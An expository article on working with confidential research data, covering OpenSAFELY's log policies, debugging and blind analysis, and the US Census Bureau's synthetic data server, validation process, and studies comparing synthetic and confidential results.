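A log file contains whatever the script would have printed on the analyst's own screen, so it is useful but risky. Analysts often print the first ten rows of a table when debugging. OpenSAFELY's *Log File Security Policy* allows this on dummy data but forbids it on real patient data, and tells users not to upload code containing such commands. If a user uploads such code, the platform's staff will discuss with them whether they have broken the rules.

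Since December 2025, Airlock has displayed only the last 10 kilobytes of each log, usually a few hundred lines. OpenSAFELY's *Truncated viewing of log files* (2025) explains that this limit further reduces the small chance of someone seeing patients' details by accident. An error that stops a script usually appears at the end of the log, so the analyst can still see it. A warning near the start of a long job may be cut off, though support staff can provide the full log in exceptional cases.

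The script with the ethnicity mistake would leave nothing suspicious in the log. To find an error like this, the analyst has to ask for summaries. The Bennett Institute recommends checking:

- how many values are missing, and whether this varies between groups of patients or over time
- whether the categories and their frequencies look right
- whether the medians and ranges of numbers are plausible
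- whether variables relate to one another as expected
- whether recording changes suddenly, perhaps because doctors began using different codes

In the vaccination example, a count of blanks would give 2,000. A table of the script's two groups against the recorded ethnicities would show which group the script had put those patients in.

At a talk to people who run and use secure research environments, someone asked Seb Bacon of the Bennett Institute whether keeping researchers away from the data made debugging harder. He answered "Not harder, slower", according to RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes*. The notes also say that looking through raw rows can give false reassurance, and recommend methods such as dual coding, in which two people write the same analysis separately and compare their results.

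This is partly right. If one in five ethnicity entries is blank, an analyst who looks at ten random rows has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one blank. If one in a thousand body mass index values is impossible, the chance that the ten rows include one is only 1 per cent. A summary showing the number of blanks and the highest value would reveal both problems. But analysts must think to ask for that summary, whereas someone scrolling through a table may notice a problem they hadn't thought to check for. NHSX, writing as a user rather than a developer, called debugging difficult.

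If a result still looks wrong, the institute suggests asking a colleague to review the code, asking a clinician to review the list of medical codes, and comparing the result with public statistics. If 15 per cent of the area's residents had an ethnicity other than White in the census, a script that found 32 per cent would need checking. Such comparisons can also test the records themselves, though few studies have a list as good as the UK Renal Registry to compare with. In *How well can we identify dialysis and transplant patients*, Santhakumaran describes a study that linked the registry to the records in OpenSAFELY to check whether the codes for dialysis and transplants in routine records picked out the same patients.

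### Evidence on testing and failed jobs

Researchers can catch some mistakes before submitting a job by running ehrQL's assurance tests on invented patients, but few seem to. Okafor's *Understanding ehrQL Feature Usage in OpenSAFELY for Health Research* (2025) found 301 Python files containing ehrQL in a search of about 65 repositories. The term `test_data`, which indicates an assurance test, appeared 17 times. Even if each appearance was in a different repository, only about a quarter of the repositories had one.

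The count is weak evidence about how carefully people test. Okafor searched the text of files on GitHub, so she could not see tests that researchers ran on their own computers and never uploaded. The search for `test_data` would also miss checks written in R or Stata, and dummy tables that a researcher had filled with difficult cases. She did not link the files to the job history, so the count cannot show whether studies with tests failed less often. She suggested making that link in future work.

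Nobody appears to have published a failure rate for OpenSAFELY jobs, but the public logs give some idea. OpenSAFELY's *Event log* for 4 to 12 September 2025 lists 25 requests, of which 11 failed, 13 succeeded and one was still running. OpenSAFELY's *Logs* for the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine show 9 failures among 25 requests in October 2022, and those for the University of Bristol show 4 among 25 from March to June 2026. The log for the Bennett Institute's own staff, who presumably know the platform best, shows 1 failure among 22 requests in June 2026, excluding three that had nothing to run.

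These pages are not a random sample, and a failed request does not always mean faulty code. The platform also records a job as failed when its user cancels it or when the platform breaks down. One failed step fails the whole request, and in one of the September requests 222 of the 224 steps had finished. Still, code often stops on the real records even though its users could first run it on dummy ones.

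Some of these failures caused only short delays. On 13 October 2022 a researcher at the London School submitted three requests for the same study within 24 minutes, and the third succeeded. But the logs cannot show how many successful requests produced wrong numbers.

### Blind analysis

Analysts who can't see the data might at least be less able to steer towards the result they want. Some physicists hide their results from themselves for this reason. In 2015 the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter urged other sciences to adopt the practice, which they call blind analysis. As MacCoun explained to Stanford News (2015), a computer holds the true data but shows the analysts a version altered with random noise, a systematic shift or scrambled labels. The analysts make their decisions without knowing which ones favour their hypothesis, and see the true results only when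 they have finished. They may do more analysis afterwards but must report it as "post-blind", and readers should find it less credible.

Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* adds that the method needs at least two people: a data manager who alters the data and an analyst who settles on a plan before learning the outcome.

An OpenSAFELY analyst writing code on dummy data is as blind to the answer as a physicist working on altered real data. But altered real data can still contain the real missing values and many of the typing errors, so the physicist can deal with them before seeing the answer. Dummy data do not contain them, so the OpenSAFELY analyst learns about many of these problems only from the first real output, which often includes the answer too. Any later change to the code is post-blind in MacCoun's sense, even if it only corrects a mistake.

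Suppose two honest analysts run the faulty vaccination script, and each sees a gap of 9 percentage points. One expected about 20, so is surprised, checks the code and finds the mistake. The other expected a small gap and starts writing the paper without checking the code.

Analysts can reduce this risk by planning their data cleaning before they see the real data, for example by setting an upper limit for age. The Bennett Institute advises this, though it accepts that it is not always possible. Analysts could also start with a job that returns only counts of missing values and value ranges, and run the main comparison later.

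Analysts could even run a true blind analysis on the platform. The script for the vaccination study could shuffle the vaccination column, giving each patient another patient's status at random. Both groups would then show a rate of about 87 per cent, hiding the real gap. But the "not White" group would still have 3,200 people, and the analyst could find out why before removing the shuffle.

OpenSAFELY does not require any of this, but it records later changes. Its *User, project, and organisation Event Logs added* (2023) describes the log as a complete record of every job request ever run. Many entries link to a comparison of the code with another version. For example, NHSX submitted job 482 after job 443. OpenSAFELY recorded a different version of the code for job 482 and one new output, a table of vaccinations by priority group and month.

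The log therefore shows that the team added the table after an earlier run on real patients, but it doesn't show why. The team may have planned the table from the start, wanted it because vaccinations had begun by then, or thought of it after seeing the earlier results. To tell which, a reader would need a plan that the team had written and dated before job 443.

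## The US Census Bureau's Synthetic Data Server, 2007 to 2022

OpenSAFELY's dummy patients are only for writing code, but the US Census Bureau hoped its synthetic files would give nearly the same results as the confidential records and could replace them for many purposes. From about 2007 to 2022, researchers could develop analyses on the synthetic files at Cornell University, and the Bureau's staff would then run the finished code on the confidential records.

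### Research data centers and the Cornell server

Researchers usually work with the Bureau's confidential records at a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a secure facility where approved researchers can open the records but cannot take results away until officials have reviewed them. In June, for example, NSF (2026) received an application for five years' access to confidential business records at the Georgetown and Stanford centers.

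A researcher has to propose a project, win approval from every agency whose records the project needs, and pass a security check. Vilhuber describes the process as taking many months, with especially long delays around 2007. A researcher could wait all that time and then find that the records did not suit the question.

Researchers could start sooner on the Cornell server. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's 2012 form, *Application to use the SIPP Synthetic Beta*, officials judged a proposal only on whether the synthetic file contained the data the project needed. Cornell then gave the researcher an account on a remote desktop with SAS, Stata, R and other statistical software. Researchers could take their results off the server, but not the synthetic files.

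When the analysis was ready, the researcher could ask for validation, which the Bureau's staff carried out on a separate, secure system.

The service was free. Vilhuber and Abowd (2015) explain in *Usage and outcomes of the Synthetic Data Server* that in return, the Bureau learned from each validation how well its synthetic data worked, and that this feedback was the legal justification for letting outsiders use the process.

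### Survey answers linked to earnings records

One of the server's two datasets was the SIPP Synthetic Beta. It imitates a confidential file in which the Bureau linked answers from the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) to the earnings that employers report on W-2 tax forms and to government records of retirement and disability benefits. For the survey, the Bureau interviews the same households several times about their work, income and family life.

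The link makes the file much more useful, because people may misremember what they earned, and a W-2 form records the amount but not the worker's education or children. It also makes the file riskier to release, since exact earnings can identify a person.

The Bureau and its partners prepared synthetic versions from 2003 to 2005 but did not release them, according to slides by Abowd and Vilhuber (2013). In the versions available in 2015, only a person's gender and the link to the first spouse they reported kept their true values. As in Rubin's multiple imputation, the Bureau drew the other values several times, making 16 copies of the file, so that analysts could see how much their results varied between copies.

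Missing values caused less trouble in these versions than they do in OpenSAFELY. The statisticians had already replaced those in the confidential file with modelled values, and the staff ran users' code on that completed file. Neither the synthetic file nor the completed confidential file therefore had missing values that a script could mishandle.

This changed in December 2018 with version 7, described in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data*. The Bureau modelled the pattern of missing values too, so the synthetic file now has gaps and users choose how to handle them. This is more work for users, but it lets them test whether their code can handle missing data.

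Users also influenced what went into the file. In 2013, for example, the Bureau added each person's state of residence, which many users had asked for. Later versions extended the earnings records to 2014 and linked mothers to their young children.

### Business records without places or firms

The other dataset was the Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database. The confidential database it was based on covers every US establishment with paid employees. An establishment is a single place of business, such as a shop or factory, and one firm may own hundreds.

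The synthetic version has 21 million records for the years 1976 to 2000, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database (SynLBD)*. Each record gives an establishment's industry, its first and last years, its payroll and number of employees each year, and whether it belongs to a firm with several establishments. The records omit the establishment's location, the identity of the firm that owns it, and the newer industry codes that US agencies have since adopted.

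A researcher could use this file to study how long new restaurants survive, but not whether they last longer in Texas than in Ohio, because the file had no locations. It also didn't identify which restaurants belonged to the same chain, so a researcher couldn't study whether a chain closes its smallest branches first.

These omissions made the file less useful even for writing code. The Bureau could have invented locations for dummy data, but it had to model them for a synthetic file, and including them would also have made real establishments easier to recognise.

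### Applications and requests for validation

The server had 186 accounts by the end of 2015, and about 300 people had registered by the time it closed. Requests for accounts rose after conference talks and a 2014 workshop that taught graduate students to use the survey file.

The most detailed figures on what applicants wanted concern the business data. They are provisional because they come from a 2015 draft by Vilhuber and Abowd that is marked preliminary, incomplete and not for citation. Vilhuber and Abowd's 2022 notice announces the server's closure and is not a finished version of the draft.

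By August 2015 the Bureau had received 100 applications for the business data and had refused 21 because the synthetic file could not support the project. Eleven of the 21 needed geographic detail, six needed information about firms, and one needed particular codes from the newer industry system. The draft does not give reasons for the other three. There were probably more unsuitable projects, since some researchers will have read the documentation and decided not to apply. The Bureau also generally approved projects that the file could support only in part.

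Only 5 of the 79 remaining projects had asked for validation. Some of the others were presumably unfinished, and Vilhuber notes that many users only tried out the data. Without validation, most users had not yet learned whether their code would run on the confidential records or whether their results would hold there.

In 60 per cent of the validation requests, the researcher wanted more results than the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board would allow. The extra results would have been easy to compute, but the more tables the Bureau releases, the more someone could learn about the confidential data by combining them.

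Users got little practice with this limit on the server, because they could produce as many synthetic results as they liked. An economics paper may report the same regression in thirty variations to show that the answer does not depend on any one choice. The code for all thirty might run correctly on the confidential data and still produce output that the board would refuse to release.

A limit on output can discourage selective reporting, as OpenSAFELY's public log can. Stanley and Totty make this point about validation in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, and also compare the process to writing an analysis plan in advance. Both worked at the Bureau and had helped run validations of the survey file.

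### The break in couples' earnings

One request for validation of the survey file came from economists who were studying marriage. Bertrand, Kamenica and Pan (2015), in *Gender Identity and Relative Income within Households*, wanted to know whether couples avoid a situation in which the wife earns more than the husband. For each couple they calculated:

wife's share = wife's income ÷ (wife's income + husband's income)

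In a large Census survey, the number of couples fell sharply just past the point where the wife earned half of the couple's income. If couples did not care who earned more, the number should change smoothly there, so the economists took the drop as a sign that couples are reluctant to let the wife out-earn the husband.

But people had reported their own incomes in that survey, and some couples may have preferred not to say that the wife earned slightly more than her husband. To rule this out, the economists needed earnings from tax records, which they could analyse through the SIPP Synthetic Beta without visiting a research data center.

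The economists found no break when they ran their analysis on the synthetic file. They asked for validation, and the Bureau quickly ran the same models on the confidential file, where the break appeared, as it had in the other data. In a 2013 working paper with the same title, the economists explain that their graph comes from the confidential records and covers 73,654 couples in which both partners had earnings.

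The Bureau has not published a detailed explanation of what went wrong, but the way it makes synthetic data may be the cause. Suppose a wife earns $49,000 and her husband earns $51,000, so her share of their earnings is 49 per cent. A statistical model replaces these amounts with plausible ones, perhaps $53,000 and $50,000. Her share is now 51 per cent, and the couple has crossed the 50 per cent line.

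If this happens to many couples, the break almost disappears. Suppose that there are 1,000 couples just below one half and 700 just above, and that the new earnings carry 40 per cent of each group across the line. The numbers, which are invented, would change as follows:

| | Just below one half | Just above one half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential data | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Couples who stay on the same side | 600 | 420 | |
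| Couples who arrive from the other side | 280 | 400 | |
| Synthetic data | 880 | 820 | 60 |

A model could reproduce average earnings and the general tendency of high earners to marry each other, and still lose this break. To keep it, the statisticians would have needed to know that the exact point where a wife's earnings pass her husband's was important. They learned this from the validation and could account for it in the next version.

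The synthetic file worked well here for developing code, since the same analysis ran on both files. But someone who trusted its results would have concluded that the break in the survey came from couples misreporting their incomes, when the tax records showed that it did not.

The economists had good reason to doubt the synthetic result because they had already seen the break elsewhere. A researcher whose idea could be tested only on the linked file would not have had this warning, and might have abandoned the idea after seeing no effect in the synthetic data, without asking for validation. No one can tell how often this happened, because such cases would leave no validation request.

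Validation confirmed that the break existed in the earnings records but did not explain it. Zinovyeva and Tverdostup (2018), in *Gender Identity, Co-Working Spouses and Relative Income within Households*, used the same server and validation service to argue for a different cause. They suggest that some spouses who work together, for example in a family business, end up with equal or nearly equal earnings. Since most wives start out earning less than their husbands, more couples reach the halfway point because the wife's share rises than because it falls, which leaves a drop just beyond that point.

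Most of their evidence comes from Finland, where they could see which spouses worked together and found the break only among those couples. The US file does not identify employers, so they looked at spouses with the same industry and occupation, who are more likely to be colleagues. The break was twice as large in this group as among couples in general. This evidence is weaker than the Finnish evidence, but the analysis shows that a second team could use the server to challenge a finding that the first team had validated there.

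Bertrand and colleagues also used Canadian tax records, but they had no direct access to the data and could not write their own code. Research assistants employed by Statistics Canada did all the analysis. The Canadian data had over 60 million yearly observations of couples, enough to show the break in much finer detail. But Bertrand and colleagues mention logistical obstacles, and they relied on public US data for most of the paper. On the Cornell server, they could write the code themselves and change it as often as they liked before submitting it.

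### Why submitted code failed

Code that worked on Cornell's server often failed on the Bureau's own computers, even though the server was meant to resemble them closely. In *Using Containers to Validate Research on Confidential Data at Scale* (2024), Vilhuber says that validation typically required substantial manual debugging. His evidence is anecdotal, from his own experience and that of the Bureau's staff, and he gives no failure rate.

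One cause was that researchers typed intermediate results into their code. Suppose a researcher wants to leave out the top 1 per cent of earners, sees that this group starts at $180,000 in the synthetic file, and writes that number into the script. If the group starts at $210,000 in the confidential file, the script will still run but will leave out too many people. The script should instead calculate the cut-off from whichever file it reads.

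This mistake is easier to make with good synthetic data than with dummy data whose earnings are obviously random. A cut-off calculated from synthetic earnings looks believable, so the researcher may forget that it applies only to the synthetic file.

Another cause was the habit of working interactively. Many social scientists run a few lines of code, look at the result, and type another command. The software keeps whatever they create in memory until the session ends. If a researcher creates a column called `married` by typing a command and never adds that command to the script, the script will still work in that session. When Bureau staff later run it in a new session on the Bureau's machine, it will stop at the first line that uses `married`.

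This failure had nothing to do with the confidential data, so the researcher could have found it by restarting the software and running the whole script on the synthetic file. The Bureau required users to submit programs that ran without errors, but many had apparently never made this check.

Vilhuber searched more than 8,000 sets of files that accompany articles in leading economics journals and found that only 30 per cent had a master script, a file that runs all the others in the right order. The search relied on file names containing "main" or "master", so it will have missed some. Even so, many economists seem to leave the reader to work out which script to run first.

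Stanley and Totty add that code often broke because the researcher had not supplied something it needed, or because the software versions on the two machines conflicted. The machines had also become less alike over the years, as had the layouts of the synthetic and confidential files. A new layout could cause trouble. For example, version 7 of the Bureau's survey file has more categories for industry and occupation than earlier versions, so a script that selects factory workers from a fixed list of the old categories might miss some of them without giving an error.

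When code failed, the staff could try to repair it themselves or return it to the researcher and wait for another version. OpenSAFELY avoids many of these failures by making users run every step in order and by packaging the software in containers, which Vilhuber now recommends for validation too.

### Longer waits and preparation for full access

In the early years, researchers usually had validated results within a few weeks, and it could take as little as a week, according to the 2015 draft. This speed was a great advantage over the research data centers. The Bureau later introduced new procedures to prevent disclosure but did not build them into the validation process. Vilhuber reports that the wait then became much longer, though he does not say how long.

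The delay weakened one of the main reasons for using the server. A researcher who gets a result in two weeks can correct a mistake and try again within the month, but when each attempt takes several months, one forgotten line of code can delay a paper for most of a year. Users told Vilhuber that they were glad to avoid a full application to a research data center but somewhat frustrated by the slowness.

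Some of them were using the server to prepare for such an application. They knew the synthetic files lacked information they needed, but they could write much of their code and explore the data while waiting for permission to see the confidential records. The server's founders had not planned this use.

In 2014 the Bureau checked 106 of the server's users against its records of research data center projects:

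| Users | Number |
|---|---|
| Bureau staff | 14 |
| Had a center project before using the server | 11 |
| Gained access to a center afterwards | 3 |
| Still waiting for approval | 6 |
| No record at a center | 72 |

Researchers who later gained access to the center began their projects there an average of 400 days after starting on the server. The six still waiting had started on the server an average of 516 days earlier. These figures suggest that people had plenty of time to prepare, but they do not measure how long approval took, because a researcher might have worked on the synthetic data for a year before applying.

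The numbers are small, and the records do not show that the nine later projects grew out of work on the server. But Vilhuber and Abowd learned from conversations at conferences that some did.

It mattered little to these users that the synthetic data might give the wrong answer, because they would soon be able to run their code on the real records and look at the rows when something went wrong. Other users also had little confidence in the synthetic results. Vilhuber reports that almost none of the articles published from the server used them, and he thinks this caution was justified because agreement with the confidential data varied greatly between projects. He still considers the synthetic files "good enough data" for developing a model.

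### What the Bureau offers now

The Cornell server closed on 30 September 2022. It had begun as a pilot and was never meant to serve many people. Grants from the National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation had paid for much of it, and in its last years the money came from Abowd's professorship at Cornell.

The Bureau still offers both synthetic datasets and will validate results from them, but under different arrangements. Since July 2024, approved users of the survey file have downloaded it to their own computers through a secure link that works for 48 hours.

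| | On the Cornell server | Survey file today |
|---|---|---|
| Where users develop code | Remote desktop at Cornell | Their own computers |
| Software for the analysis | SAS, Stata, R, Matlab and others | SAS or Stata, if they want validation |
| Who matches the software to the Bureau's | Mainly the server's operators | The user |
| Fastest validation | About one week | Seven business days |

Users no longer need to connect to Cornell, but nobody now maintains an environment for them that resembles the Bureau's. They must write code that works with the Bureau's versions of SAS or Stata and follows its file-naming rules. The staff accept code only after it runs without error on the synthetic data. If it then fails on the confidential data, the staff return it to the user for correction.

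Users must also round their results, follow the disclosure rules and fill in a memo describing the output they want released. The Bureau accepts uploads only at the beginning and middle of each month, so a small correction may wait about two weeks before staff look at it. The Bureau also limits how much output each project can have and advises users to save validation for their final results.

This advice makes sense for an agency with few staff, but users who save validation until a paper is nearly finished may discover problems when they have the most work to redo. The first validation may show that the synthetic data gave the wrong answer, as it did for Bertrand and colleagues, or that the code contains a mistake.

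According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Validating Results*, the Bureau also accepts only SAS and Stata code for the business data and warns of large delays because of limited resources. It still validates results from both datasets for free when it has the resources. The Bureau strongly urges researchers to request validation before publishing and does not guarantee that results from the synthetic files alone are valid.

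## How often synthetic and confidential data give the same answer

The synthetic survey file did not show the break in couples' earnings that Bertrand and colleagues were looking for, but one missing result is little evidence of how reliable the file is in general. Stanley and Totty (2024), in *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?*, tested it more widely by comparing the results of the same analyses on version 7 of the SIPP Synthetic Beta and on its confidential original, which covers about 783,000 people.

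Stanley and Totty produced more than 500 statistics. Some were descriptive, such as averages, medians and counts. The others came from regressions, which estimate how much an outcome changes with one factor while holding others constant. Every analysis involved earnings, and several repeated published studies. Unlike outside users, Stanley and Totty could see every confidential result, so their comparison includes effects that a user might have stopped pursuing after finding nothing in the synthetic data.

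### Building the file one variable at a time

The Bureau made the synthetic file by sequential regression, which generates each variable from the ones before it, as in the earlier statin example. For instance, once each invented person has an age and education level, another model uses these to predict earnings.

Suppose this model predicts $52,000 for a 43-year-old with a degree. The program draws from the spread of earnings around that prediction, so one graduate may get $46,000 and another $71,000. Without this step, all 43-year-old graduates would earn the same. The model for the following year starts from each graduate's invented earnings, which keeps each invented career consistent.

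Each model is fitted to real values but predicts from synthetic ones, so an error in one model can affect later ones. If the education model assigns degrees to too many young people, the earnings model will give them graduate-level earnings.

For each variable, the Bureau's staff chose the type of model, the permitted values and the other variables the model would use. They then generated the whole file four times, and users average their results over the four copies.

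### How the answers compared

The median error was 8 per cent for descriptive statistics and 24 per cent for regressions. If a regression on the confidential file gave 10, a median-sized error would make the synthetic answer 7.6 or 12.4.

The figure for regressions depends heavily on a single study of disability insurance applicants. In their shorter chapter on the same tests, Stanley and Totty report that leaving out that study halves the median error to 12 per cent.

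They also checked whether a researcher would have drawn the same conclusion from both files, using 94 regression estimates with confidence intervals, the ranges that show each estimate's uncertainty. An estimate is statistically significant if its interval excludes zero. Two estimates led to the same conclusion if both were significant with the same sign, or if neither was significant.

| Conclusion from the synthetic file | Estimates | Share |
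|---|---|---|
| Same as from the confidential file | 59 | 63% |
| Missed a significant effect | 31 | 33% |
| Found a significant effect that the confidential file did not have | 2 | 2% |
| Found a significant effect in the opposite direction | 2 | 2% |

The synthetic and confidential estimates had the same sign, regardless of significance, 79 per cent of the time. When the conclusions differed, the synthetic file had nearly always failed to show an effect, because random draws blur relationships and a model that leaves a relationship out pulls it towards zero. Only 4 of the 94 synthetic estimates would have led a researcher to pursue an effect that was absent or reversed in the confidential data. Finding an effect in such a file is therefore a fairly good reason to ask for validation, but finding none is only a weak reason to drop the idea.

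The confidence intervals agreed less well. Only 52 per cent of the synthetic intervals overlapped with the confidential ones, and 35 per cent contained the confidential estimate, even though the synthetic intervals were nearly twice as wide on average. Generating four copies allows for random variation between them, but all four come from the same models and share those models' errors. The samples were also very large, which makes intervals narrow, so the intervals can fail to overlap even when the estimates are fairly similar.

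Whether two answers agree also depends on what the researcher wants to know. The regression put college graduates' earnings above those of people who had not finished high school by 141 per cent in the tax records and 206 per cent in the synthetic version. Both results show that graduates earn much more, which may be enough for choosing a research question. But the synthetic figure would be badly wrong for calculating whether a grant for students would pay for itself.

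The 63 per cent can't be read as the chance that a new project will get the right answer, because the 94 estimates cover only a few topics and many use the same method on the same people. Stanley and Totty also favoured well-known relationships, while a researcher with a new question may be looking for something the Bureau's modellers never considered.

Stanley and Totty nevertheless regard their figures as a minimum for future synthetic data, and they give a good reason to expect improvement. Newer methods, such as decision trees, can produce more accurate files than the regressions the Bureau began using in 2003. They add that the confidential file has errors of its own, so a difference between the files does not always mean the synthetic one is less accurate. But this matters little to someone developing code for validation, because the Bureau will run the code on the confidential file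 as it is.

### Which analyses went wrong, and why

The synthetic data reproduced medians better than means. Extreme values are the most likely to identify someone, so the synthesis tends to alter them. Suppose nine people earn $40,000 and one earns $640,000. Their mean is $100,000 and their median is $40,000. If the synthetic file gives the top earner $940,000 instead, the mean rises to $130,000 and the median stays the same. In Stanley and Totty's tests, median earnings were almost identical in the synthetic and confidential files for every group they compared, while mean earnings were somewhat too high in the synthetic file.

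The synthetic file reproduced changes in a person's earnings over time poorly. The Bureau modelled the amount a person earned each year rather than the change from the year before. If a woman earned $40,000, $41,000 and $42,000 over three years, the models might produce $43,000, $38,000 and $45,000. Each amount is plausible, and her average is off by only $1,000, but her small, steady rises have become a fall and then a large jump. The standard deviation of a person's earnings over time was, on average, about twice as large in the synthetic file as in the confidential one.

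Regressions that compare the same people at different times are less reliable on synthetic data. When Stanley and Totty estimated the effect of an extra year of schooling by comparing different people, one analysis gave a 9.2 per cent rise in earnings on the confidential file and 7.0 per cent on the synthetic one. When they compared the same people's earnings over time, the rise was 7.7 per cent on the confidential file and 4.2 per cent on the synthetic one. They also reran ten estimates of this second kind, all more elaborate, from a published study, and only one remained positive and significant on the synthetic file.

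Relationships also disappeared when a model left out one of the variables. Some economists estimate the value of schooling from people's quarter of birth. American children born early in the year traditionally started school at an older age, so they could legally leave with slightly less schooling. Because a birthday is otherwise unlikely to affect earnings, this difference can be used to separate the effect of schooling from that of ability. The method gave a return of 22 per cent for each extra year of school on the confidential file, but only 11 to 13 per cent on the synthetic file, which was not statistically significant. The Bureau's model for education had not used the date of birth, so the synthetic file lacked the link between birthdays and schooling.

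Data that users add later have the same problem, because the Bureau's models could not have accounted for them. Stanley and Totty matched each person to the minimum wage in their state and year. Teenagers' wages rose with the minimum wage in the confidential file but not in the synthetic one, because the models had drawn the teenagers' earnings without regard to the minimum wage. Across all the regressions that used such outside data, the synthetic answers were almost unrelated to the confidential ones.

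Small errors can also add up when a user combines variables. In a typical month, the share of people with positive earnings in the survey differed by about one percentage point between the files. But over a full year, 75 per cent of people had positive earnings in the synthetic file, compared with 68 per cent in the confidential one. A person has no earnings for the year only if all twelve months are zero, so a single stray payment in the synthetic file is enough to count them as having earnings.

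Confusing zero with small amounts probably also damaged the disability study, which asked whether people had any earnings before and after they became disabled. Replacing zero earnings with an invented $5 hardly changes the average, but it counts a person who isn't working as working. In one version of the analysis, the effect of receiving benefits was more than ten times as large in the confidential file as in the synthetic one.

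One result matched much better than these explanations would suggest. During the Vietnam War, a lottery gave each birthday a number, and men with low numbers could be drafted. After the lottery, draft-eligible men earned 11.43 per cent less on the confidential file and 11.65 per cent less on the synthetic file, relative to other men and to their own earlier earnings. Stanley and Totty find this particularly encouraging because eligibility depended on a man's exact date of birth. But the cut-off was 195 in the first lottery and 95 in the third, so older men were more likely to be eligible. Part of the earnings gap between eligible and other men may therefore come from their ages, which a synthetic file can preserve without linking particular birthdays to earnings.

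According to the National Academies' *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024), avoiding such failures requires that the models used to generate the data include, as special cases, all the models analysts may later run. No agency can fully meet this requirement with hundreds of variables and unknown users.

An agency can at least ask which analyses users are likely to run. *Providing Access to Confidential Research Data Through Synthesis and Verification* (2017) describes a synthetic file of US federal employees. Its makers asked experts and the government's personnel office which analyses to test, ran them on both the synthetic and the confidential data, and used the differences to improve their models. The experts suggested analyzing pay by race and gender. The office suggested figures it already published, because users would trust the file more if it reproduced them. Users can also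 compare the file with published figures themselves, but this is a weak check, because a file can match every published total and still have the wrong relationship between race and pay.

### Measuring how far two intervals overlap

Counting matching conclusions treats a near miss and a complete failure alike. Karr, Kohnen and colleagues (2006), in *A Framework for Evaluating the Utility of Data Altered to Protect Confidentiality*, introduced a measure that distinguishes them. If the confidential data give a confidence interval from L to U and the synthetic data give one from L* to U*, the overlap score is:

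J = ½ [overlap ÷ (U − L) + overlap ÷ (U* − L*)]

"Overlap" is the length that the two intervals share. The formula divides it by the length of each interval and averages the two fractions.

Suppose the confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.30 in the confidential data and from 0.20 to 0.50 in the synthetic data. The two intervals overlap from 0.20 to 0.30, a length of 0.10. This is half of the confidential interval and a third of the synthetic one, so the overlap score is J = ½ (0.50 + 0.33), or about 0.42. Identical intervals score 1. Despite the modest score, a researcher would find a significant positive effect in either file, because both intervals lie above zero.

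Averaging the two fractions keeps a very wide synthetic interval from scoring well just because it contains the confidential one. A synthetic interval from −10 to 10 would be useless to the researcher because it would contain almost any result in this example. It would cover all of the confidential interval, but the overlap would be only 1 per cent of the synthetic interval's length, so J would be about 0.5.

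Scores can be high for simple statistics. *Privacy Protection for Youth Risk Behavior Using Bayesian Data Synthesis* (2022) reports on a partly synthetic version of a survey of US students. The interval for the share who described themselves as heterosexual was 0.807 to 0.827 in the confidential data and 0.801 to 0.830 in the synthetic data, a score of 0.845. Most of a further set of estimates scored above 0.885, but drug use scored only 0.310 because very few students used drugs.

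Real research projects have had much more mixed results. Vilhuber gives the scores for six validation requests from five users of the Cornell server. Each request contained many estimates, so the table shows how their scores were distributed. A quarter of the estimates scored at or above the figure in the fourth column.

| Request | Synthetic data | Mean score | Top quarter starts at | Highest score |
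|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A, first | Business | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| User A, second | Business | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| User B | Business | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| User C | Business | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| User D | Survey | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| User E | Survey | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

In user A's second request, roughly three-quarters of the intervals from the synthetic data did not overlap with those from the confidential data, yet at least one estimate scored 0.92. If user A had checked that estimate first, the synthetic data would have seemed excellent. For user B, at least a quarter of the intervals were practically identical in the two files.

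The best and worst requests both used the synthetic business data, so a single quality rating for that file would have misled one user or the other. The table does not include what the users were studying, and Vilhuber selected the six requests, so their average is weak evidence about the server as a whole.

Stanley and Totty suggest that the survey file might have handled changes over time better if the Bureau had modelled them directly, as it did for the business data. That may be right for changes over time, but three of the four business requests still had mean scores of 0.22 or less.

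Carr, Wiemers and Moffitt (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to Estimate Earnings Dynamics*, compared the same two survey files only on how people's earnings change over time. Vilhuber says their findings and Stanley and Totty's are broadly similar to his own, in that agreement varies greatly from one result to another.

### How realistic a stand-in should be

These results have led to different views about how much effort an agency should put into realism. Stanley and Totty want synthetic data to be as accurate as privacy allows, even where users can ask for validation. Each validation takes staff time, keeps the researcher waiting and releases a little more information about the people in the file. If users could rely on synthetic medians, the Bureau would not have to validate them.

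Accurate synthetic data also help a researcher choose an analysis. Someone planning a study of disabled workers needs to know whether the file has enough of them, whether their earnings vary enough to study and whether a simple model fits. Dummy data cannot show any of this. Stanley and Totty suggest that journals could review papers based on synthetic results, with validated results to follow. But at the accuracy they measured, reviewers would often see no effect where the confidential data had one.

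A researcher who chooses an analysis this way may pick the one that the synthesis happened to preserve. Stanley and Totty reran a study of how minimum wages affect employment among people in their sixties. Some versions of the regression gave similar answers on the synthetic and confidential files. The versions that compared people with themselves showed an effect in the confidential file and almost none in the synthetic one. A researcher with only the synthetic file might have rejected those versions because of a fault in the data.

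Accurate synthetic data reduce the need for validation only if users know which results to trust. Users of the Cornell server were wary of synthetic results, and Stanley and Totty accept that researchers may not trust them even when they are accurate. They propose publishing more about the models behind the data, so that a user could see, for example, that the education model left out birthdays. But the Bureau withheld many of these details to stop anyone reconstructing the original records. Another option is a verification server, which reports how close a synthetic result is to the confidential one without releasing the confidential result.

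Vilhuber puts more weight on fast validation. He wants it to take only hours, and argues that users would then accept lower-quality synthetic data. The data would still have to be complex enough to develop real models on, but the models would not have to give the right answers.

Cruder data are also safer to release. The National Academies warn that even fully synthetic data can let an attacker work out whether a particular person was in the original file, especially if the synthetic records closely match real ones. Stanley and Totty agree that accuracy and privacy conflict in principle, but in their experience no synthetic version of a survey with hundreds of variables has yet come close to being accurate enough to threaten privacy.

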